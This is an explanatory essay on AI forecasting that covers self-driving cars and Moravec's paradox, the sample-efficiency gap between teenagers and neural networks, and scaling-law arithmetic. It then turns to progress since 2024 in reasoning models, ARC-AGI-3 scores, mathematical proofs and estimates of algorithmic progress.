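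Driving falls in between. Its controls are simple, and a comment on Brooks's post quoted two specialists who thought this made it a good problem for AI. Alex Kendall of the self-driving company Wayve said the basic choice is left, right, straight on or stop. Jeff Schneider of Carnegie Mellon said a car only has to look a few seconds ahead and gets constant feedback, unlike a program learning a game in which the reward comes at the end of a long maze.

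But a driver has to see well and guess what other people will do. Another reader described a 16-year-old who brakes when a football rolls into the road, because a child may follow it. In winter the same driver sees children building a snowman and drives over a snowball of the same size. This takes some knowledge of children but almost no skill with the hands. Moravec's paradox would therefore suggest that driving is harder than it looks but easier than jobs that also need skilled hands. That fits the present fairly well. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, while Brooks expects the dexterity of usable humanoid robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

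### Is the paradox true?

In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would sample from all tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. Plenty of tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers pay little attention to either kind. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, which makes their strengths look opposite. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* reaches a similar conclusion, that the two kinds of difficulty are poorly correlated rather than opposite.

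This is a good objection to using the paradox as a general law. Narayanan also warns that the paradox can give false comfort. People used to cite computer vision as a skill that was easy for humans and hard for machines, but it improved dramatically around 2012, and robotics could do the same. Still, the weaker version is enough to undermine Brooks's claim that driving is a very low bound. If a task's difficulty for humans doesn't match its difficulty for machines, we can infer little from most adults' ability to drive about when machines will do it, or about what else they will be able to do first.

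Narayanan has a different explanation for why some reasoning has been easy to automate. Chess has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, whereas it has no equally quick way to find out which legal arguments are good. He therefore expects machines to do well in closed domains and to struggle in open ones, whether or not the work is physical.

His account and Erdil's agree that AI should be able to do mathematics before plumbing. They disagree about work that is intellectual but messy, such as running a company. Erdil expects AI to take over substantial parts of senior management fairly early, though a lack of data may slow this down, while Narayanan thinks superhuman reasoning in such domains may be a myth. The evidence is still thin. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy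 work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it include simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments are much closer to the disputed kind of work than driving is.

### Cats, cars and problems on paper

In July 2026 Yann LeCun and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, disagreed about how close AI is to human intelligence. LeCun pointed out that there were no Level 5 cars and no robots as smart as a cat. Wilson argued that AI already beats most people at most problems on paper.

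LeCun had made a similar point before, in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, where he asks what kind of learning or reasoning we still need to get Level 5 cars and household robots.

If Moravec was even roughly right, both men can be right about the facts. Cats evolved over a very long time to see, balance and pounce, but not to solve equations. On his explanation, we would expect machines to be excellent at equations and poor at pouncing. The comparison with a cat shows that today's machines lack something important, but it doesn't show that they need it to do a tax return or prove a theorem.

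A recent paper LeCun co-wrote makes the comparison harder to use as a general test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are truly general and calls AGI a flawed concept. If people are specialists too, moving through the physical world is one of their specialities, and a machine that is bad at it may still be very good at something else.

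Wilson's claim also has a limit, because a problem on paper comes with everything the solver needs written down. Many jobs also require someone to remember what happened last month, learn from it and notice that a colleague is unhappy, and the DeepMind researchers found current models weak in these areas. Beating most people on paper is therefore strong evidence that a model can handle exams and proofs, but weaker evidence that it can do a whole job, even a desk job.

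Driving is a fair test for any AI that a company says can learn anything a person can. The tests in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that washes dishes and puts them away, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. AI has since reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Tesla has not published the figures that would show whether its cars meet the driving standard.

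The slow progress of self-driving cars should change expectations about desk work much less. Suppose, for illustration, that progress on cars had a 90% chance of being this slow if AI that could do most desk work was decades away, and a 70% chance if such AI was close. Someone who began with even odds that it was close should then lower that to 44%. The two chances are similar because small onboard computers and the danger of mistakes would have slowed progress on cars in either case. Christiano made a similarly modest adjustment after losing his bets. He said losing had tempered his expectations, but he still gave a roughly 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts.

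The adjustment should be larger for an electrician or a nurse. Like driving, their work depends on seeing well, reacting quickly and avoiding irreversible mistakes, but it also requires skilled hands.

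## Why does a teenager learn to drive with so little practice?

Small onboard computers and the danger of mistakes help to explain why self-driving took so long, but not why people learn to drive so quickly. Yann LeCun has raised this question for years. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he noted that a teenager who has never driven can learn with about 20 hours of practice. The best driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably. In *Learning From Observation*, he estimated that programs that imitate drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours and programs that learn by trial and error need millions, and he wrote that "clearly we're missing something big."

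A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or practice to reach a given skill. Larger models tend to be more sample-efficient, so people who believe in scale can hope that size will eventually close the gap with humans. Dwarkesh Patel argued in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it can't.

### How large is the gap?

Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as practice. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 88,000 hours, at 15 hours a day. Waymo's study of scaling laws for driving used 447,000 hours of data. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its software, or 400 million hours at an average of 25 mph.

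| Teenager's experience | Waymo study's data | Tesla customers' driving |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 22,000 times as much | 20 million times as much |
| 16 years awake | 5 times as much | 4,500 times as much |

Patel's range fits Tesla's total, but Tesla probably doesn't train on every mile, since most miles are uneventful. The Waymo figure gives a much smaller gap, but it covers only one study, not all the training behind the company's cars. The comparison also favors the teenager, because new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and a company can't remove the driver from a car that drives like a beginner.

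The gap is clearer for language. Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a word is roughly one token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 100 trillion has seen 500,000 times as much.

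### What would unlimited parameters buy?

Perhaps the models are too small. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, another tenfold or hundredfold increase in size might give models human sample efficiency.

Patel answers with the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss is a fixed floor plus a penalty for limited size, A/N^a, and a penalty for limited data, B/D^b. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of compute between the two in the best way. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The extra parameters lower the size penalty by about 0.34%, because a is 0.34. The missing data raises the data penalty by about 0.28%, because b is 0.28. At the best division, these changes cancel out:

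0.34 × size penalty = 0.28 × data penalty

The size penalty is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data penalty. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the total loss any worse. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the data needed falls by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely large model would need about 12% of the original data, a reduction that Patel rounds to a factor of ten. He thinks people manage with a thousandth to a millionth. Going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion, to match his count of the brain's synapses, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

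The exact constants make little difference. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula with both exponents at 0.353, which gives a factor of 7.1. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give almost the same factor. When both exponents equal b, the factor is 2^(1/b), so a thousandfold saving would require b to be about 0.1.

The starting point matters more. Companies often train small models on far more text than the best division of compute calls for, because they are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. For such a model with 8 billion parameters, removing the size penalty would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 58 with the original constants and 175 with the corrected ones, both well short of a thousand.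 Something similar may apply to self-driving cars, whose networks have to be small, although Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to text.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds for one architecture and one training method, and it assumes the model trains on each token only once, though developers can also repeat text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but that the benefit of further compute shrinks quickly after that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula by counting each repeated or machine-written token as some fraction of a fresh one.

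Kim and colleagues tested how far a better training method could go with no limit on compute but only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel's young adult has encountered. With the ordinary recipe, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse, because the models fitted the text too closely. The team fixed this by penalizing large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual. They estimate that with unlimited parameters, this would match the ordinary recipe trained on 2.29 times as much data, and that combining the predictions of many separately trained models would raise the figure to 5.17. The best combination they built, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75.

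The same group got a larger saving when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens and then combined, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, though some of it came from better training settings that the comparison model didn't have. Changes of method can therefore save more data than Patel's calculation allows, but none of these savings is close to a factor of a thousand.

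A deeper problem is that the calculation measures performance by loss. People are worse at guessing the next word than even the language models of 2022, so a person with 200 million words of experience never reaches the loss that the formula holds fixed. Patel's factor of 8.5 is the difference between two models with the same loss, while his much larger gap is between models and people with roughly similar skills.

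The choice of data matters too. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that a model trained on general web text will learn forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns much advanced mathematics. With better-chosen text, a smaller model can learn the mathematics from less data. The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for this because it describes a fixed mix of text. Its predictions also get worse the further they go beyond the training runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found this when extrapolating to up to 50 times the compute of those runs, and extrapolating to unlimited parameters goes much further.

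Patel's calculation is still good evidence that just making today's models larger won't make them learn as people do. It is weaker support for his conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve, because nobody has measured a person's curve.

### What the teenager already knows

Samuel Knoche argues that most of the apparent gap between teenagers and neural networks comes from comparing unequal learners. A teenager spends nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people before the first driving lesson. A neural network that starts with random parameters has to learn all this while it learns to drive.

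His best evidence is an experiment by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, fetches a key and reaches a door. They didn't tell the players the goal. They then changed how the game looked, but not how it worked, and gave each version to 120 new players.

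| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Those blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder a different colour | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. Several gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty. Prior knowledge makes people much faster.

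A smaller game allows a direct comparison with AI, and the result is less favourable to Knoche. People finished the original version with about 3,000 key presses and a version with unfamiliar textures with about 6,500. A trial-and-error learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million in both. Removing the familiar textures cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600, which is still very large. But the players still knew how gravity worked and what the arrow keys did. Dubey and colleagues struggled to finish the larger game themselves when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, despite having played earlier versions hundreds of times.

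Knoche adds that trained models can learn quickly too. A leading language model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Patel replies that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while even a pre-trained model needs huge numbers of practice tasks to become good at a new kind of work. Both observations seem right. Models adapt quickly to tasks close to what they already know, but they need far more practice than a person does to gain a lasting skill in less familiar work.

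### Evolution, eyesight and blindness

People might inherit some of their head start. Patel doubts that evolution explains much of it, because he estimates the genome at about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. His figure is too high, since the genome's 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, fit into less than one gigabyte. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for the brain's learning, and that people acquire the equivalent of trained parameters during their lives. If he is right, the genome is better evidence for an efficient learning method than for a large store of inherited knowledge.

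People also learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that all the senses provide the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is still well below a leading model's training data. Knoche estimates that by age 12, the eyes alone have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large text corpus contains. These estimates differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive, such as the same bedroom wall every night.

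People who are blind from birth provide a better test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, believes vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. Yet blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing senses. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, though he cites no measurement.

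This is strong evidence that human intelligence doesn't depend on large amounts of sensory data. It is much weaker evidence about how much visual experience a driver needs, because blind people can't learn to drive an ordinary car. It also leaves open whether the kind of experience matters more than the amount. A blind child can pick things up, ask what they are and learn from the answer, while a language model in pre-training can't choose what text it gets next.

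### Practising in imagination

Knoche thinks much of the remaining gap exists because people probably learn a world model and practise inside it, while language models mostly don't. A world model predicts what will happen after each possible action. A program that practises inside one needs less real experience because it can try many actions that it never takes in reality.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Atari video games. Before each move, the program predicts the results of several possible moves and chooses the most promising. It also revisits old games as its world model improves, so it can learn from the same experience more than once. After about two hours of play on each of 26 games, it beat the human score on 15. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

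The program scored 61,810 on Asterix, compared with 8,503 for the human player, but only 100 on Private Eye, compared with 69,571. On Freeway it scored zero, no better than random play. Knoche notes that it did best when points came often, and worst when a player had to explore for a long time before earning any. A person's prior knowledge should help most in the games that require this exploration.

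Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a program called Dreamer 4 without any real practice. It learned to predict the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside its own predictions. It was the first program to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training, and it did much better than an earlier program that had learned from about 100 times as much data. When only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' key presses, Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when all of them did.

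But Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of its hour-long games, while an experienced person takes about 20 minutes. The recordings it learned from would take 106 days to watch without a break. Dreamer 4 is impressive evidence that a program can learn more from the same data, but it doesn't show that a program can learn from as little data as a person needs.

World models also benefit from scale. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes an earlier version of Dreamer, found that larger models performed better and needed less data. Knoche concludes that closing the gap will probably take more compute, because imagined practice, planning and repeated study all use compute to reduce the need for real experience. That fits the broad version of the scaling hypothesis but not the strict one, because these methods are new.

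Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count too. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, trained on about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important, because he doesn't believe that people rehearse anything like that much, even unconsciously. For a car company, though, replacing real miles with imagined ones solves much of the problem, because real miles cost money and endanger people. The number of imagined miles matters more to someone asking whether the brain has a better way of learning.

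### Could a program with a childhood learn to drive?

Byrnes has also proposed a fairer comparison than the one between a teenager and an untrained network. A general learning program would first get the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, including virtual worlds, videos and books, and then 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. He argues that no known program would then drive as well as a human, because if one could, somebody would already have trained a driver this way, which would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

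This is the best argument that something is missing from current methods, because it also allows the machine experience comparable to a childhood before it learns to drive. Its weak point is inferring that current methods can't do this because nobody has done it. A suitable program might need a computer too large to fit in a car, or more compute than anyone has been willing to use on the experiment.

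Knoche takes roughly that position. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few familiar improvements to its training, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what Byrnes would allow. So even if Knoche is right, much of the gap would remain, and he agrees that matching people will take some new ideas about how programs learn.

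People who think an idea is missing can disagree about what follows. A sceptic may conclude that human-level AI is far off, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes worries that someone will find the missing method, and he guesses that a single gaming graphics card could then train a human-level system. If he is right, today's systems may need huge computers because their way of learning is poor. We can't infer from the size of the gap how long it would take to find a better one.

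### When does the gap matter?

Inefficient learning is less of a problem for a company than for a person. Patel notes that a person who had to read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent developer would not have much of a career. An AI company can pay for that training once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

Suppose that teaching a model a skill costs $100 million, while teaching a person costs $20,000. If the model is cheap to run, it becomes the better deal once it saves the company from training more than 5,000 people. Similarly, Waymo doesn't have to teach each new car from scratch, so the need for so much data can delay driverless taxis without preventing them.

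Knoche agrees that this could be enough to transform much of the economy. He writes that AI could stay a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate many jobs quickly. People would keep an advantage when work changes faster than a company can retrain its models, or when automation costs more than the wages it saves. For example, an office assistant's knowledge of one manager's habits is valuable to that office but may not be worth an expensive training run. A model can make up for some of the missing training by keeping notes and rereading them, as long as the notes contain what it needs.

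Robotics is harder because useful data is scarce and slow to collect. Patel points out that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work. He also expects people to keep an advantage in some desk jobs. Software engineers regularly face problems unlike those in the training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

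According to Patel, the labs plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Experiments like those of Kim and colleagues seem well suited to this, because they use small models and the loss provides an automatic score. But a method that saves data at 200 million tokens may not save as much at 20 trillion, and testing it at that scale takes a very large computer.

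## What has driven AI's progress since 2024?

Late in 2024, adding compute seemed to improve AI less than it had before. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it a modest advance for such a large and expensive model. AI then improved faster over the next two years than it had before, although the history of the AI winters had made a stall a reasonable expectation. People still disagree about how much of that progress to credit to compute.

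### Did scaling fail with GPT-4.5?

The scaling laws predict a roughly modest advance from more compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute reduces the loss above its theoretical minimum by only about 30%, and users may or may not notice the improvement.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam:

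ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that gets half the questions right would get 69% right. The period effect measures improvements that spread across the whole field, which by the end of the study had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The developer effect measures the effect of each company's own techniques.

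In the data Mertens and colleagues studied, Meta's Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first part and GPT-4.5 had the best in the last. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, enough to explain the entire improvement. They also found that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's, which fits the complaints about GPT-4.5.

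The factor of 5,000 is probably too high. Llama 2 70B had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, and 5,000 times that is 4 × 10²⁷. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size, but the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. But even a 500-fold increase would have contributed about three times as much to the log-odds as the shared improvements did. This suggests that scaling still worked but had become an expensive way to get a better model.

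A cheaper way to improve AI had already appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, combines many tests into one index of ability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

### Unfamiliar games and famous proofs

One of the largest gains came on ARC-AGI-3, the test made of games the models have never seen. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, but people can solve all the games. The scores below come mostly from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

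| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Under 1% | |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The highest score on the standard setup in November was the 81.2% that Infobae reported. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize foundation, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

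A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the test setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% because the official software threw away its reasoning after every action. OpenAI said that the same model beat Opus 5 when its reasoning was kept. But GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as much on the standard setup as GPT-5.6 had two months earlier, so that gain must have come from the model.

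ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning games in fewer actions than AI. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is an exception to the pattern Dwarkesh Patel describes, in which models need far more practice than people, though Astra had an enormous amount of training beforehand. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of human-level AI.

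Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians use those zeros to study how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

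In September, OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations for moving fluids (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). In October, the company released 706 significant results at once (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

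The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day. They said in a statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He says in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps he hadn't yet mastered.

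The models may be doing more than recombining what people had already tried. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used completely different ones (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

### Where the gains came from

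According to Epoch AI, the compute used to pre-train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the yearly growth in compute, so most of that growth has come from spending more.

Reinforcement learning probably made the largest difference in mathematics and programming, where a computer can grade the answers. It works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts give it a 47% chance of at least one success to learn from. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.6%, and nearly all the compute is wasted. A better pre-trained model can therefore learn from harder problems, which makes pre-training and reinforcement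 learning complements.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move from conventional models to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. At the usual growth rate, developers would have needed about 17 months to increase pre-training compute that much. There is less public evidence about how long reinforcement learning will keep improving models, because companies publish few of the measurements behind claims like Dario Amodei's that the gains are steady.

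This training also needs problems, practice environments and graders, many of which people have to make. A chemist might write a hard question with a checkable answer, or a programmer might build a copy of an office program for a model to practise in. Start-ups now specialise in such environments, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a set of interviews with 18 people at these firms and at AI labs. Because people do this work, this source of progress depends on money and skilled labour as well as compute. A model can write some of its own exercises, but that works best where a program can check them.

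Inference compute, which a trained model uses to answer, can matter as much as training compute. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows each run's score and total cost.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
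| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the standard setup, each increase in reasoning effort from low upwards raised the score, but the gains shrank each time after the first two steps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores usually level off as models think for longer. Oddly, the run at maximum effort was also the cheapest, probably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves. On the adapted setup, effort hardly affected the score. Much of the apparent need for more thinking was a need to remember earlier thoughts, which better software met without a larger model.

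Longer thinking is most useful when something can reject the bad answers, as Lean does with flawed proofs. Lean can't check a wedding plan, and Understanding AI gives planning a wedding as one example of a task that might still be hard for models after they solve the toughest problems in mathematics.

Tools and agents help in a similar way. When a separate setup let Astra write and run code, it built its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Since Astra scored higher in less time, longer thinking can't be the whole explanation.

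Companies also use compute to find better methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. In 2025, roughly half of it went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. In 2024, most of the compute for research and training went to experiments rather than to the final training of new models. Trial and error on this scale is close to what the broad version of the scaling hypothesis describes.

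### Can anyone separate compute from algorithms?

The standard attempt is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and asked how much less compute a newer model needed to reach the same loss. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N with an "effective" number that grows every year:

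N_eff = N × e^(g × years)

If the growth rate g is 0.7, a model with a billion parameters does as well as a model with two billion did a year earlier. They treated the training data the same way. They fitted the growth rates to the data and found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over the whole period, this made training about 22,000 times more efficient, but the growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement.

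Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the factor of 22,000. They removed the improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Compared with an LSTM, the main kind of language network before 2017, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate savings together, because some of the improvements partly do the same job. Adding published estimates for other inventions brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

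Their explanation is that the biggest inventions help more at larger scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and squeezes everything so far into a running summary, whereas a transformer, the design behind today's language models, can look back at any earlier token directly. If the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, its advantage keeps widening. Let the removable loss fall as C^−a for the LSTM and C^−b for the transformer. The LSTM then needs more compute by a factor proportional to

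C^(b/a − 1)

If b is a fifth larger than a, a millionfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about 16 times larger. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the large training runs of 2023 and estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and data as Chinchilla did, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had advised, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all the smaller inventions together cut it by 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, which narrows the gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate to 6.5-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla method, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms. At a very small scale, all the decade's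 inventions together might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20.

This is an important result, but it relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the researchers used the curves to predict results with many thousands of times more compute. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The researchers only studied inventions up to 2023, so their figures are little help in judging reinforcement learning or agents.

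The result also undermines the idea of a single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a later improvement in which only part of the network processes each token. Compared with an LSTM, these models seem to become 63% more efficient each year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they stay about twice as efficient throughout, so their advantage doesn't grow.

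Estimates therefore vary widely. The last column of the table shows what share of the yearly growth in effective compute, again measured in logarithms, would come from compute itself if compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training at large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 62% |
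| Amodei | His guess in 2025 | 4 times | 54% |
| *From AGI to ASI* | A later estimate that it cites for modern models | 6 times | 47% |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level of ability, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 28–37% |

Amodei's guess appears in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and the sixfold estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The highest figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), includes improvements made after pre-training. It measures how quickly models that use less compute catch up with an ability that another model already has. Mertens and colleagues also found rapid catch-up, with the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro falling 50-fold among the major developers. But a small model can learn from a larger model's answers, so some of its efficiency comes from compute used on the larger one. MIRI's figure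 is therefore a poor guide to what improves the best models.

For the best models, compute probably accounts for somewhat more than half of the progress in pre-training. But this percentage means less than it seems to because, as in computer chess, it depends on which change one counts first. The transformer made large computers worth buying, and it would have been a much smaller improvement without them.

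### New ideas, or new ways to spend compute?

The strict hypothesis that existing methods only needed to be scaled up did badly after 2024. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces how the methods changed. In 2018 researchers adjusted a model separately for each task, and later they gave one large model a few examples instead. They then trained models on instructions and human preferences, and after that they developed reasoning models and agents that use tools.

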